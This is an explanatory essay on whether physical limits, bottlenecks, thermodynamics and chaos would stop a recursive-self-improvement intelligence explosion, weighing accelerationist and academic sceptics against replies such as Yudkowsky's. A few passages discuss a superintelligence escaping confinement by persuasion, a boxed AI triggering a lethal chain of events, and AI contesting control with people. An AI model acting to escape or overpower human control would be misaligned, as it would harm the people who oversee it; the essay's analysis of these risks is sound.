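# Physical limits and bottlenecks as accelerationist arguments against an intelligence explosion

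## The intelligence explosion and the argument that physical limits prevent it

An intelligence explosion is a period in which AI systems improve AI far faster than human researchers could. The mechanism is recursive self-improvement, a feedback loop in which better AI does the research that produces still better AI. Views differ on how suddenly this could happen. In a fast takeoff, AI would go from roughly human level to far above it within days to months. "Foom" is slang for the most sudden form, and *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2*, an essay critical of the idea, says it would take days or hours.

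Philosophers and science fiction writers once did most of the writing on this subject, but that has changed. *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report by Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), discusses the step from human-level AI to superintelligence. In *The Goodhart Singularity*, Reed (2026) calls the expectation that superintelligence will arrive shortly after AI research is automated "almost the default story of AI progress", though he doubts it.

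Some of the most vocal doubters of an intelligence explosion want AI to develop faster. They expect it to become very capable, but they think electricity, chips, laboratory experiments and the laws of thermodynamics will limit self-improvement to a pace that societies can absorb. Some academic sceptics reason similarly but don't share their politics.

### Good's argument

The idea of an intelligence explosion comes from the British mathematician Irving John Good, who had worked with Alan Turing on early computers. In *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* (1959), Good wrote that once people had a good enough machine, they could have it design a better one, and an "explosion" would follow. He gave a fuller version of the idea in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965).

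Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses even the cleverest human at every intellectual activity. He argued that because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines than people can, and human intelligence "would be left far behind". The first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

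This argument gives a reason to expect improvement at each turn of the loop, but it includes no estimate of how long a turn takes or how much material and energy it uses. Good knew that the machine would be large and costly. He said that supercooled components would be valuable because they draw little power, and he estimated that simulating a whole brain, at ten dollars per artificial neuron, might cost a hundred billion dollars. He doubted that backers would provide more than a small fraction of that before seeing a working machine.

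Good gave only one sentence to the cost of going beyond human level. If engineers could build a machine of ordinary human intellect, he thought it fairly probable that "at double the cost" the machine could be ultraintelligent. Much of the later dispute depends on whether that guess is right. Scarcity hardly matters if going from human to far superhuman ability takes twice the resources, but it may decide whether an explosion happens if the step takes a million times the resources. Good also thought it more likely than not that the machine would be built in the twentieth century. It was not, so his argument for the self-improvement loop was evidently little help in predicting when it would start.

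### Three feedback loops

Good mentioned in passing that a machine might improve itself gradually "by acquiring new equipment", so his idea covered more than a program that rewrites its own code. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025), from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to very advanced AI, distinguishes the routes by which AI could speed up AI development.

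In the software loop, AI takes over the work of researchers and engineers at AI companies. It improves the training algorithms, the data and the techniques for getting more out of a trained model, which produces better AI on the same chips. In the chip design loop, AI does the research of firms such as Nvidia (which designs AI chips), TSMC (which manufactures them) and ASML (which makes the machines that print them), so each chip does more. In the chip production loop, AI and robots mine the materials and build and run the factories, which increases the number of chips.

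The table gives Forethought's rough estimates for each loop. The last column measures "effective compute", which is computing power adjusted for how efficiently the software uses it. An order of magnitude is a factor of ten.

| Loop | Work that AI takes over | Main wait in each turn | Room for growth before physical limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Research and engineering at AI companies | About three months to train a new leading model, less for adjusting an existing one | About 12 orders of magnitude |
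| Chip design | Research and development at chip companies | Many months to fit new technology into factories and print a stock of chips | About 6 orders of magnitude |
| Chip production | All labour for building and running chip factories | Years to build a new factory | About 5 orders of magnitude using energy captured on Earth |

If past trends hold, the software figure alone corresponds to about four advances as large as the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4, OpenAI's language models of 2020 and 2023. Forethought stresses that the uncertainty is very wide.

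Forethought expects the software loop to start first because its work is entirely virtual, AI companies can generate the necessary data themselves, and the delays are short. Chip production comes last because it needs advanced robots, and robotics has progressed slowly. An explosion through software alone would be the most sudden kind, but if the software loop proved weak, the slower loops could still drive an explosion. In one of Forethought's scenarios, progress begins at about the pace of 2020 to 2024 and accelerates until AI's effective compute doubles in months or less. Any argument from scarce chips is complicated by the fact that a shortage constrains the software loop directly, but the chip production loop could end the shortage.

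### Why accelerationists deny a runaway

Effective accelerationism, or e/acc, is an online movement that favours the fastest possible technological growth and justifies this with thermodynamics. According to The New Atlantis' *Tech Strikes Back*, a Twitter user under the pseudonym Beff Jezos introduced it in May 2022. Forbes later identified him as Guillaume Verdon, a Canadian physicist who had worked on quantum computing at Google before founding Extropic, which develops physics-based AI hardware. In *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* (2022), Beff Jezos and bayeslord, a pseudonymous co-founder of the movement, argued that the laws of physics make futures more probable if matter captures more usable energy in them, and that intelligence and capitalism both help capture it. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen brought similar ideas to a wider public with *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*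 (2023), which lists both pseudonyms among its "patron saints".

Verdon argues for speed on the grounds that delay would sacrifice AI's benefits and that competition can correct mistakes. In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Guillaume Verdon*, he calls the potential upside of AI unimaginable and warns against forgoing it. Asked whether there is a middle ground between a halt and full speed, he answers that the market will be cautious because companies and consumers do not put capital into things that harm them.

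Correction of this kind takes time, because customers have to notice a harm and rivals have to build something better. A takeoff lasting days would not leave enough time for either. A runaway might also give one developer an overwhelming lead, and Verdon told the podcast Manifold in 2026 that the greatest danger he saw was a huge gap in AI capabilities between companies or countries. Some of e/acc's own commitments therefore become reasons for caution if an explosion is likely. The case for central control of AI would lose one of its most urgent arguments if physics ruled out an explosion, though other dangers, such as deliberate misuse, do not depend on a runaway. Verdon has a further motive for wanting that case to fail, since he regards safety as "the perfect cover for centralization of power".

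The *Notes* describe the movement's aim as hastening the "technocapital singularity", the far limit of the process by which technology and markets adapt. Verdon's doubts concern the pace. On the Lex Fridman Podcast, he gave two reasons for doubting a singularity at a finite date: the speed of light and other physical limits prevent growth from becoming infinite, and learning to control matter takes many samples, either from nature or from accurate and expensive simulations. The first reason doesn't rule out an intelligence explosion, because growth could stop far short of infinity and still carry AI from human level to well beyond it in a month. The need for samples bears more directly on whether AI could advance that quickly.

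### Ceilings, bottlenecks and delays

Popular arguments use the word "limit" for obstacles that have different effects.

More effort can bring a technology to a physical limit sooner, but cannot push it past that limit. Ordinary computing, for example, is limited by the minimum energy needed to erase one bit of information. Few serious writers deny that such limits exist. Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* describes endless progress as a feature of simplified models that is implausible in reality. The disagreement is over how high the limits are, since a limit twelve orders of magnitude above today's level would do little to restrain the early part of an intelligence explosion.

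A bottleneck is a scarce input that limits output even when the other inputs are plentiful. A pizzeria with one oven can bake only so many pizzas an hour, however many cooks it hires. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad points out that if engineers can speed up nine-tenths of an algorithm but not the remaining tenth, the whole can become at most ten times faster, because the last tenth takes as long as before. The arithmetic is correct, but even a tenfold speedup in AI research would fit a decade of progress into a year.

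A one-off delay postpones growth but does not slow it afterwards. For example, a new data centre may have to wait for its first connection to the electricity grid, but once it is connected, the wait has no effect on how fast it runs. Such a delay can still be valuable to people who want time to prepare.

Recurring delays are harder to classify. If every turn of the software loop requires a new three-month training run, the wait acts as a limit on the rate, because the loop can turn only four times a year however clever the AI is. Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) calls the time one turn takes the "generation time" and gives it a pivotal role in its mathematical account of whether growth merely accelerates or heads towards infinity. But the wait could shrink, since AI might find quicker ways to train models or build factories. Some improvements, such as fine-tuning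 an existing model, already take much less than three months.

Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, shows how the obstacles can overlap. Thorstad explains its decline partly by the size of transistors, which are now only about ten times as wide as an atom and so are nearing a ceiling. He also cites two bottlenecks, the heat that dense circuits produce and the billions of dollars that a new factory costs. Engineers may find ways around some of these obstacles, but he expects growth to slow while they look. He is probably right that AI will face a similar mixture. How much growth slows, and for how long, depends on which kind of obstacle matters most.

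### The form of the argument

Most arguments that physical limits prevent an intelligence explosion share a structure, whatever scarce thing they put in the place of X:

1. An explosion needs input X.
2. X cannot grow as fast as AI capability.
3. More intelligence cannot replace X or make do with less of it.
4. So X stops the explosion before it matters.

The argument about chips is that AI needs them to run, chip factories take years to build, and no amount of cleverness makes up for missing chips, so self-improvement stalls.

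Premise 1 is seldom disputed, since every AI system needs some hardware and power, as Good took for granted. Premise 2 is often true over a period of months, because a company can train a new model much faster than anyone can build a factory. It is weaker over longer periods because it assumes that AI does not affect the supply of X, whereas AI helps to supply X in the chip design and chip production loops.

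The argument depends much more on premise 3. The pizzeria with one oven could add salads to the menu, or reorganise the kitchen so that the oven is never empty. Economists measure this flexibility with the elasticity of substitution, which is how easily one input can replace another. In AI, the obvious substitute is better software, which gets more capability from the same chips. Forethought estimates that a human learns with the equivalent of about 10^24 arithmetic operations. If the first AI to match top human experts takes 10^29 to train, it would be a hundred thousand times less efficient. If those figures are roughly right, large savings are possible, since the brain already achieves them.

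That is evidence against the strongest reading of premise 3, that intelligence can never get more out of a fixed supply of chips. It leaves open how quickly researchers could find the savings and how many chips their experiments would need. Thorstad doubts they could find them quickly. He argues that researchers in any field make the easy discoveries first, and that the remaining ones are hard for artificial researchers too.

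The earlier lines do not support the words "before it matters" in line 4. They imply at most that X will hold growth back at some point, which could be when AI is slightly better than the best human researchers or when it is a million times more productive. The hypothesis Thorstad rejects requires sustained, accelerating growth until machines are orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average human. He cites the philosopher David Chalmers, who imagines a machine as far above the cleverest human as that human is above a mouse. Evidence that growth would stop before producing such a machine may not be evidence that it would stop before AI could do a decade of research in a year.

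The same goes for time. If each cycle of the loop required a three-month training run, that would be strong evidence against a takeoff in hours but almost no evidence against one that took two years.

Thorstad adds that a single bottleneck is enough to slow the whole process, and that the burden of proof therefore falls on people who predict an explosion. The point about slowing is fair, and several partial obstacles could together slow progress more than any one alone. But to show that bottlenecks would stop the process rather than just slow it, a sceptic needs to estimate how far AI can reduce its need for the scarce input, and how capable it will already be when it can reduce that need no further.

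## "Intelligence is not magic": what the slogan shows

Sceptics have a short way of saying that cleverness cannot make up for missing chips, energy or data: "intelligence is not magic". The phrase can carry three different claims:

- No mind can break the laws of physics, however intelligent it is.
- Extra intelligence brings diminishing returns, so each increase helps less than the one before.
- A superintelligence could do little that people cannot do already.

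All sides accept the claim about physics. Diminishing returns are also common, though people disagree about how soon they set in. Only the third claim, that a superintelligence could do little more than people can, would make an intelligence explosion unimportant if it were true, and it needs its own evidence.

Accelerationists are not the only people who use the phrase. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, often warns about AI's dangers, and he wrote one well-known version. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), he imagined "a country of geniuses in a datacenter" and argued that even this country would run into practical limits, because intelligence "isn't magic fairy dust". He found it equally implausible that better-than-human intelligence would add very little. These views are consistent, because physical limits could constrain a superintelligence without preventing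 it from making a substantial difference.

Arena Magazine's *Life, Liberty, and Superintelligence* (2025), an essay that opposes basing AI policy on "preemptive safety", repeats that intelligence is not magic but credits the point to Amodei. Newport's *Why Are We Talking About Superintelligence?* says that AI "is not magic" while arguing that progress is stalling well short of superintelligence. Newport's argument is about what engineers can currently build, and the slogan does not support it.

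### The distance between physical law and human ability

We can't infer how close people are to a limit from the fact that a law imposes it on every mind. For example, nothing can travel faster than light, but it doesn't follow that a horse is about as fast as transport can get.

AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023) compares three games to show how much the room for improvement above human ability varies. Most children learn to force a draw at tic-tac-toe, so a superintelligence could not do better. The best computer has been stronger than the best human at chess since 1997. Nobody can plan a pinball shot through more than a few bounces, and no machine could either. The same physical laws apply to all three games, so the room for improvement has to be judged task by task.

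The pseudonymous writer Expertium argues that people also misjudge what is impossible. In *Intelligence Is Not Magic, But Your Threshold For "Magic" Is Pretty Low* (2025), a post on the forum LessWrong, Expertium agrees that no intelligence can override physics, but gives five examples of human feats that already look like magic. Trevor Rainbolt, who plays a game of guessing where photographs were taken, identified a picture of plain blue sky as Indonesia. The artist Stephen Wiltshire drew New York on nineteen feet of paper after twenty minutes in a helicopter. Magnus Carlsen played chess blindfolded against ten people. The FBI negotiator Chris Voss talked two armed bank robbers into surrendering by telephone, and Joaquín "El Chapo" Guzmán ran his drug empire from prison. Expertium thinks the last two examples should worry anyone who hopes to confine a superintelligence.

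Other LessWrong users found weaknesses in most of the examples. They noted that Rainbolt's video collects his best guesses, and that he attributes his skill largely to practice. A camera can also record a skyline. Guzmán had suitcases of cash for bribes, and his brother ran the cartel while he was in prison. Robbers surrounded by police already have good reasons to surrender. These objections are mostly right, since specialists with long practice and a rich prisoner are poor evidence of what general intelligence can do. But the examples do show that intuition is a bad guide to which feats are possible. One commenter added that an AI might combine many such skills and run in many copies at once, which no human specialist can do.

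Technology provides better evidence than individual talent. Ben Wheatley (2025), in *It isn't magic*, lists heart transplants, satellite navigation, smallpox vaccines and dozens of other achievements that would once have seemed supernatural. All of them obey physical law, which therefore allows far more than people in earlier centuries could have guessed. The list is good evidence against a low ceiling, but people needed experiments, industries and a great deal of time to produce what is on it, so it is no evidence that a brilliant mind could have done it all in a month.

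### The case for diminishing returns

The neuroscientist Konrad Kording developed a more careful version of the slogan with the labour economist Ioana Marinescu. Kording's *Intelligence saturation* starts with baseball. A player's brain has to predict the path of the ball, allow for wind and coordinate dozens of muscles, so intelligence helps. But an infinitely clever brain would still miss some balls, because an arm can only move so fast and muscles contract at fixed rates. On a given task, more intelligence helps less and less, which Kording calls "intelligence saturation".

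Kording applies the idea to the whole economy, which he divides into information work, which people can do remotely, and physical work, which needs bodies and equipment. He says the price of using a language model halves about every six months, while factory equipment improves much more slowly. Each kind of work needs the other. AI can write excellent lesson plans, but pupils still benefit from having a teacher in the room. As information work becomes abundant, physical work increasingly limits what the economy can produce. He therefore expects the effects of AI to be significant but bounded.

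The baseball example is convincing partly because it holds the player's body fixed. An engineer who wanted to hit more balls could build a machine with a faster arm. One of Kording's readers argued similarly that if robots mainly lack intelligence rather than better hardware, smarter AI would speed up physical work too. Kording says everything depends on how easily virtual output can replace physical output, which he thinks economists should be measuring. Depending on the settings, his model produces anything from a singularity to almost no effect, and he considers the settings in between the most realistic. That may be right, but it is a judgement about numbers that the physics of a baseball player's arm cannot settle.

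Amodei recommends asking about the "marginal returns to intelligence", meaning how much a little more intelligence would help with a particular problem. Particle physicists have plenty of theories but too little accelerator data to choose between them, so Amodei doubts that superintelligent physicists would do drastically better, except perhaps by getting a bigger accelerator built sooner. In gene editing, the scarce input seems to have been ingenuity. Biologists had known since the 1980s about the bacterial immune mechanism behind the gene-editing technique CRISPR, but took another 25 years to realise that they could use it for editing in general. Amodei expects AI to improve itself, but with a smaller effect than many people imagine, because other scarce inputs will eventually limit what the extra intelligence can achieve.

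François Chollet, who created the Keras software for building neural networks, went further in his essay *The impossibility of intelligence explosion* (2017). He denied that anyone could make a mind arbitrarily intelligent by improving its brain alone, and compared the attempt to trying to raise a factory's output by speeding up the conveyor belt. He suggested that a human brain in an octopus's body might not survive more than a few days, since it comes prepared for hands and a human head. He also argued that children who grow up outside human culture do not develop human intelligence, and that people with extraordinary IQs do not gain extraordinary power over the world. Chollet concluded that our environment limits our intelligence more than our brains do, and that intelligence improves through civilisation as a whole. Better AI would contribute to that process, but other parts of it would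 become bottlenecks.

### Yudkowsky's reply

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers to warn about superintelligent AI, co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). His *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (MIRI, 2017) answers Chollet passage by passage.

Yudkowsky's main objection is that Chollet's reasoning would apply equally well to chimpanzees. A chimpanzee also depends on its body, upbringing and surroundings, and even the cleverest chimpanzees do not build rockets. An observer who applied Chollet's reasoning to them would conclude that no human could walk on the Moon. Yudkowsky also argues that exceptional people do not mark the limit of what minds can do, because human brains all share nearly the same design, and Einstein's was not a hundred times larger or ten thousand times faster than anyone else's.

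The comparison shows that a better brain can make an enormous difference. It is weaker evidence about speed, because humans had modern brains for a very long time before they had rockets. Chollet can reply that the difference came from culture, which takes generations to accumulate.

Yudkowsky's answer is AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned the board game Go in 2017. Human masters learn from stronger players and a vast record of past games. AlphaGo Zero started with neither, played against itself for three days and became far better than any of them. So in at least one field, a machine quickly made up for the lack of a long human tradition. But Go is a favourable case, because the rules are completely known and a computer can play against itself without waiting for anything in the outside world, whereas a scientist who wants to know how a new material behaves has to make some.

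Chollet also appealed to the "no free lunch" theorem, which implies that no method of solving problems beats chance on average across all possible problems. Yudkowsky replied that this average includes worlds with no patterns, whereas ours has many. He illustrated this with Laplace's rule of succession, a formula for predicting a coin that may be biased. After M heads and N tails, the probability that the next toss comes up heads is

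(M + 1) / (M + N + 2).

After four heads and no tails, the formula gives a 1/6 chance of tails. After 150 heads and 75 tails, it gives about a 2/3 chance of heads. It adapts to a coin with any bias, and if the coin is fair, it does only slightly worse than always guessing 50%. Someone who always assumes a 73% chance of heads does well with one particular coin and badly with most others. In a world with patterns, some ways of learning are more general than others, and the theorem gives no reason to think that humans have the most general one.

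Yudkowsky accepts that any mind needs experience to learn a new task, but this doesn't settle how much it needs. An AI might learn to use an octopus's body in three days rather than three decades. He calls the underlying mistake "bounded, therefore harmless". For example, a supernova's heat is finite, but a fireproof suit would not protect anyone from it.

His reply even includes an estimate of diminishing returns. He guesses that if AI researchers could think a thousand times faster, progress might become only fifty times faster, because they would still have to wait for experiments. Computers a thousand times as fast, he thinks, would probably make research at most five times faster. He offers no calculation for either guess. Still, the first illustrates how an intelligence explosion could happen despite severe bottlenecks. The researchers would lose 95% of their extra speed but still do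 a year's work in about a week.

Chollet observed that physics did not progress faster in the second half of the twentieth century than in the first. Yudkowsky broadly agrees that progress has been steady, but blames bureaucracy, which he would not expect to hamper a single unified AI. He does not argue for this at length. Thorstad's explanation, that researchers make the easy discoveries first, seems at least as plausible, and an AI without bureaucracy would still face that problem.

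Chollet has since compared gains in intelligence to making a ball rounder, where more work hardly matters once the ball is nearly spherical. Towell, who quotes the comparison in *Intelligence is a Shape, Not a Scalar*, agrees that intelligence is not a single quantity like height but thinks Chollet is mostly wrong. They disagree about how close human intelligence already is to the limit. In chess and Go, people turned out to be far from the best possible play. Chollet would need evidence that AI research is different, and that human researchers are already near the limit of what anyone could do with their computers and data.

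### Chaos as a limit on prediction

Chaos provides the clearest examples of tasks at which extra intelligence achieves little. In a chaotic system, such as the weather, a small error in measuring the present becomes a large error in predicting the future. If the first error is δ₀, the error after a time t is roughly

δ(t) = δ₀ · e^(λt),

where λ, the Lyapunov exponent, is the rate at which errors grow. A forecast stops being useful when the error reaches some size Δ, which happens after a time

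T = (1/λ) · ln(Δ/δ₀).

Because of the logarithm, huge gains in precision make a forecast last only slightly longer. Suppose that errors grow tenfold each day. If a forecaster's measurements become a thousand times more precise, the initial error is a thousand times smaller, but it grows back to its original size in three days, since 10 × 10 × 10 = 1,000. The forecast therefore lasts only three days longer. Making the measurements a million times more precise instead would add six days.

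Heninger (2023), in *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball*, found that uncertainty about the ball's position grows about fivefold every time the ball hits a disk. After 12 bounces, an error the size of an atom is as large as the disks. On these figures, knowing the ball's position to within an atom's width instead of a millimetre, a roughly ten-million-fold gain in precision, would let someone predict only about ten more bounces.

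Better instruments cannot remove the error entirely. Heninger and Johnson (2023), in *Superintelligence is not omniscience*, point out that quantum physics guarantees some uncertainty at the scale of atoms, and that chaos can magnify it until it affects things people care about. For forecasts more than about ten days ahead, they say, detailed weather simulations do worse than averages from past years. They conclude that some skills have low limits for any mind, while many others leave ample room to outperform humans.

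On the Lex Fridman Podcast in 2023, Verdon used the same mathematics to argue against estimating "p(doom)", the probability that AI eventually kills all or most humans. When Fridman asked for his estimate, Verdon declined to give one. He argued that errors in predicting a complex system grow exponentially, and that civilisation is far too chaotic for anyone to estimate the odds accurately. He was not arguing that chaos would keep a superintelligence weak.

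Verdon has a fair point against anyone who gives a precise figure for the odds of doom, but if nobody can estimate those odds, nobody can say that they are low either. He also doubts his own forecast less, saying in the same answer that the laws of physics favour growth and that people should therefore accelerate. Chaos does not always prevent people from estimating probabilities, as tables of average rainfall show. However, Heninger and Johnson add that in some chaotic systems the averages themselves change unpredictably. Civilisation may well be one of these systems.

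Verdon also asks people who expect doom to set out each step that would lead to it and assign each a probability. Very often, he says, he finds an "unphysical or highly unlikely" step in the chain. A step that breaks physical law would rule out any scenario that depends on it, but an unlikely step is a weaker objection, because many different chains of events may end in the same disaster and each would need its own rebuttal. He gives the example of an AI that reaches human level and suddenly works out how to build nanobots. Drawing on nearly a decade of using AI to engineer matter, he says that this is much harder than people think. His experience is evidence that the step is difficult, but not that it is physically impossible.

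Some stories of doom fail because of chaos. AI Impacts describes one in which an AI locked in a box says something that slightly changes its listener's tone of voice in the next conversation, which sets off a chain of events that ends with factories building deadly nanomachines. No intelligence could predict that chain of events. AI Impacts adds that few people's worries depend on such a plot.

### Controlling what nobody can predict

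A system that nobody can forecast may still be easy to control. Heninger himself describes how expert pinball players keep the ball away from the disks as much as they can. They catch it with the flippers and aim for a ramp that scores points and sends the ball back to them. In the LessWrong discussion of *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball*, a reviewer quotes the essayist Gwern, who says that professionals can go for days without losing a ball and stop mainly from fatigue. The real limit on predicting bounces therefore puts no comparable limit on the score.

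The arithmetic of growing errors also explains why frequent correction works. Suppose again that errors grow tenfold a day, and that a system must stay on course for thirty days. A single push at the start would have to be accurate to one part in 10³⁰ of the error that is tolerable at the end. With daily measurement and correction, each correction only has to be accurate to a tenth of that tolerable error, because any remaining error has just one day to grow before the next correction. In the same discussion, a commenter gives the example of fusion reactors, where the plasma is extremely chaotic and would escape within milliseconds. Fairly simple controllers hold it in place because they react so quickly.

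A controller can sometimes work without prediction. *Chaos alone is no bar to superintelligence* mentions a double pendulum, which normally swings chaotically but stays upright if its support vibrates fast enough. The post also objects that arguments from chaos would seem to rule out human planning too. People plan successfully by finding regularities in the world and relying on them. A builder can put a waterproof roof on a house without knowing next month's weather. To show that a superintelligence would have little advantage, a sceptic would have to show that people have already found nearly all the useful regularities.

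Steering a chaotic system requires continually observing it and acting on it in time, so a machine with poor sensors or slow equipment would lose much of the benefit. Commenters on Heninger and Johnson's post add that opponents can fight back by correcting the machine's interference or making their own choices at random. In a contest between a superintelligence and people, access to the physical world could therefore matter as much as skill at planning.

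The computer scientists Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman argued that unpredictability would remove much of a superintelligence's advantage over people. In AI Impacts' summary, they say detailed predictions help with short-term goals, while long-term goals depend on rules of thumb, where superior intelligence helps less. They cited Swedish data in which doctors, lawyers and economists had higher cognitive abilities than mayors, members of parliament and chief executives. They concluded that people using specialised AI tools could compete with a superintelligence. AI Impacts doubts this, because leaders may have been chosen partly for charisma, which would explain the data just as well, and because people are bad at many things that are not inherently unpredictable. Extra intelligence may help less in chaotic conditions and still be enough to decide a contest.

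Chaos matters even less to the software loop. AI researchers do not need to forecast the final value of every number inside a model. They train the model, measure its performance and keep the changes that help. An AI doing the same work could correct its mistakes after each test, so its pace would depend much less on forecasting than on how long the tests take and how much computing power they use.

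## Thermodynamics as a limit on computing

Every test an AI researcher runs uses electricity and gives off heat, and some accelerationists think this helps rule out a sudden intelligence explosion. In June 2026, Verdon told Manifold that people worried about AI had expected a human-level system to improve itself overnight. He said this was because they did not necessarily understand optimisation theory or the "thermodynamic limits" to computation.

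Verdon did not say where those limits lie or how an AI would reach one overnight. Physicists and engineers have calculated several, and their results differ by many orders of magnitude depending on the kind of machine they assume.

### A drive and a ceiling

Verdon's movement more often uses thermodynamics for the opposite purpose, to argue that growth is bound to happen. According to the second law of thermodynamics, entropy (roughly, disorder) never decreases in an isolated system. In the same interview, Verdon ties progress to a generalised version of this law. He argues that systems persist by getting better at predicting their surroundings, and he calls the resulting progress inevitable.

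The claim that thermodynamics drives growth and the claim that it limits computing need separate evidence. The second law allows living things and economies to grow as long as they give off enough heat, but it is also consistent with a lifeless Moon. To show that growth is inevitable, Verdon needs a further theory about which systems arise and survive. The limit on computing doesn't depend on such a theory, and people who reject everything else in e/acc still have to accept it.

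Verdon seems to think that the ceiling is still far off. Even at human level, he told Manifold, "we're just getting started". He compares the singularity to the edge of a black hole, which looks like a break in space from far away, although a traveller would cross it smoothly. He also treats a civilisation's intelligence as the power it uses multiplied by the intelligence it gets from each watt. The thermodynamics of computing limits only the intelligence per watt, while the power used depends separately on electricity supply.

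### The least energy needed to erase a bit

In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer worked out the least heat that a computer must give off when it erases one bit. Before the erasure, the bit may be 0 or 1. Afterwards it is 0 in either case. The memory has gone from two possible states to one, so its entropy has fallen by k ln 2, where k is Boltzmann's constant, about 1.38 × 10^-23 joules per kelvin. Total entropy cannot fall, so the surroundings must gain at least as much. At a temperature T, that takes heat of at least

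E = kT ln 2.

At a room temperature of 300 kelvins, this comes to about 2.9 × 10^-21 joules.

One joule is therefore enough to erase at most about 3.5 × 10^20 bits. *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (Takahashi and Hayashi, 2026) uses this figure as a benchmark. A human brain runs on about 20 watts, or 20 joules a second. With the same power, a machine at the Landauer limit could erase about 7 × 10^21 bits a second.

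An arithmetic operation erases more than one bit. If a chip adds 3 and 5 and keeps only the answer, it destroys information, because 2 and 6 would also have given 8. Forethought reasons that an operation on two 8-bit numbers takes in 16 bits and returns 8, so it erases at least 8 bits. Forethought rounds this up to 10 bits to allow for intermediate steps, which puts the limit at about 3 × 10^19 operations per joule.

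Real chips use far more energy. *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024), by the research group Epoch AI, which tracks AI trends, gives 1.4 × 10^12 operations per joule for Nvidia's H100 chip when it works with 16-bit numbers. Forethought put the figure for chips available in March 2025 at about 10^13.

Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, estimated how energy-efficient conventional silicon chips could become. They added up the energy a chip loses in switching transistors, charging the wires between them, and leaking current through transistors that should be off. Earlier estimates had concentrated on the transistors, but in modern chips the wires can account for the largest part of the energy used in switching. The paper's central estimate, meant to be right only to within an order of magnitude, is 4.7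 × 10^15 operations per joule with 4-bit numbers.

| Hardware or limit | Operations per joule | Energy per operation, as a multiple of the minimum for erasing one bit |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100, 16-bit (Epoch AI) | 1.4 × 10^12 | About 250 million |
| Chips available in March 2025 (Forethought) | About 10^13 | About 35 million |
| Best possible conventional chip, 4-bit (Ho and colleagues) | 4.7 × 10^15 | About 74,000 |
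| Landauer limit, 8-bit (Forethought) | 3 × 10^19 | About 10 |

Operations on shorter numbers use less energy, so dividing the third row by the first would overstate the room for improvement. Forethought, relying on Epoch AI's work, estimates that conventional chips could become about 200 times more efficient. If efficiency keeps rising by 40% a year, they will reach that limit in about 16 years. Reaching the Landauer limit at the same rate would take about 44 years and require some new kind of hardware. AI that was good at designing chips might shorten both periods, but physics doesn't determine by how much.

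Takahashi and Hayashi extend the limit from erasing to learning. A machine with a fixed amount of memory can keep learning only if it overwrites something, so every bit it learns and retains releases at least kT ln 2 of heat. This minimum is tiny compared with the energy used in training. A model with a trillion parameters of 16 bits each stores 1.6 × 10^13 bits, and writing them all at the limit would release about 5 × 10^-8 joules. Large training runs use megawatt-hours of electricity, and a single megawatt-hour is 3.6 × 10^9 joules. Takahashi and Hayashi describe such limits as conceptual yardsticks that current hardware is far from reaching.

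### When a computer becomes a black hole

Dan Roberts, in *Black Holes and the Intelligence Explosion*, looks for a ceiling that no redesign could remove. Roberts, a physicist at MIT and a fellow at the venture capital firm Sequoia, imagines an AI that keeps adding chips without end. If it packs N identical servers together, their mass grows in proportion to N, but the radius of the pile grows only as the cube root of N. A mass M becomes a black hole once it fits inside a radius of

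R = 2GM/c²,

where G is Newton's gravitational constant and c is the speed of light. This radius grows in proportion to N, so it must eventually overtake the radius of the pile. For servers like Nvidia's, Roberts finds that this happens at roughly 10^37 chips, which would weigh about as much as a hundred million Suns.

By Roberts's count, GPT-4 needed about 10^4 chips to train, which leaves 33 orders of magnitude. Money would run out much sooner. If each generation of training cluster costs ten times as much as the last, he expects only about five more before one costs as much as the world produces in a year. Signals also take longer to cross bigger clusters, since nothing travels faster than light.

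Roberts concludes that physical limits probably matter if people imagine AI as an infinitely powerful god, but probably don't if they regard it as a technology. That seems right, because the black-hole argument, like Verdon's point about the speed of light, rules out only infinite growth.

### Cannell's argument from the brain

Jacob Cannell, who has studied neuroscience, chips and machine learning as an engineer, argues for a much lower limit. In *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2*, he reasons roughly as follows:

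1. A foom requires several orders of magnitude more intelligence within days or hours. An AI can get this only from more chips, more efficient chips or more efficient software.
2. The brain already gets about as much useful computing out of a joule as conventional hardware can, so redesigned chips will not bring such a gain.
3. Making or acquiring enough additional chips takes far longer than days.
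4. Evolution and AI researchers have arrived at similar ways of learning, so a sudden gain of that size in software is also unlikely.
5. A foom is therefore unlikely.

On this view, doing far more thinking than brains can do requires more energy and chips. Premise 2 is a response to Yudkowsky, who wrote that the brain is roughly half a million times less efficient than the thermodynamic limit. He pointed out that neurons must pump thousands of ions across their membranes to prepare for each new signal.

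Cannell estimates that the brain handles about 10^14 signals a second between neurons on 10 watts, which is 10^-13 joules, or about 600,000 electronvolts, per signal. A million-fold improvement in energy efficiency would leave less than one electronvolt per signal, which Cannell says is too little for a conventional machine to do the same work reliably.

Since the Landauer minimum is only 0.018 electronvolts, one electronvolt may look generous. But heat constantly jostles the parts of a circuit, and the chance that it pushes a bit over an energy barrier E is roughly

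e^(−E/kT).

With a barrier of kT ln 2, the chance that thermal noise flips the bit is one half, so the memory would be no better than a coin toss. A barrier of one electronvolt, about 56 times as high, brings the chance below one in 10^16. A signal between neurons needs still more energy because it does more than store one bit and has to travel.

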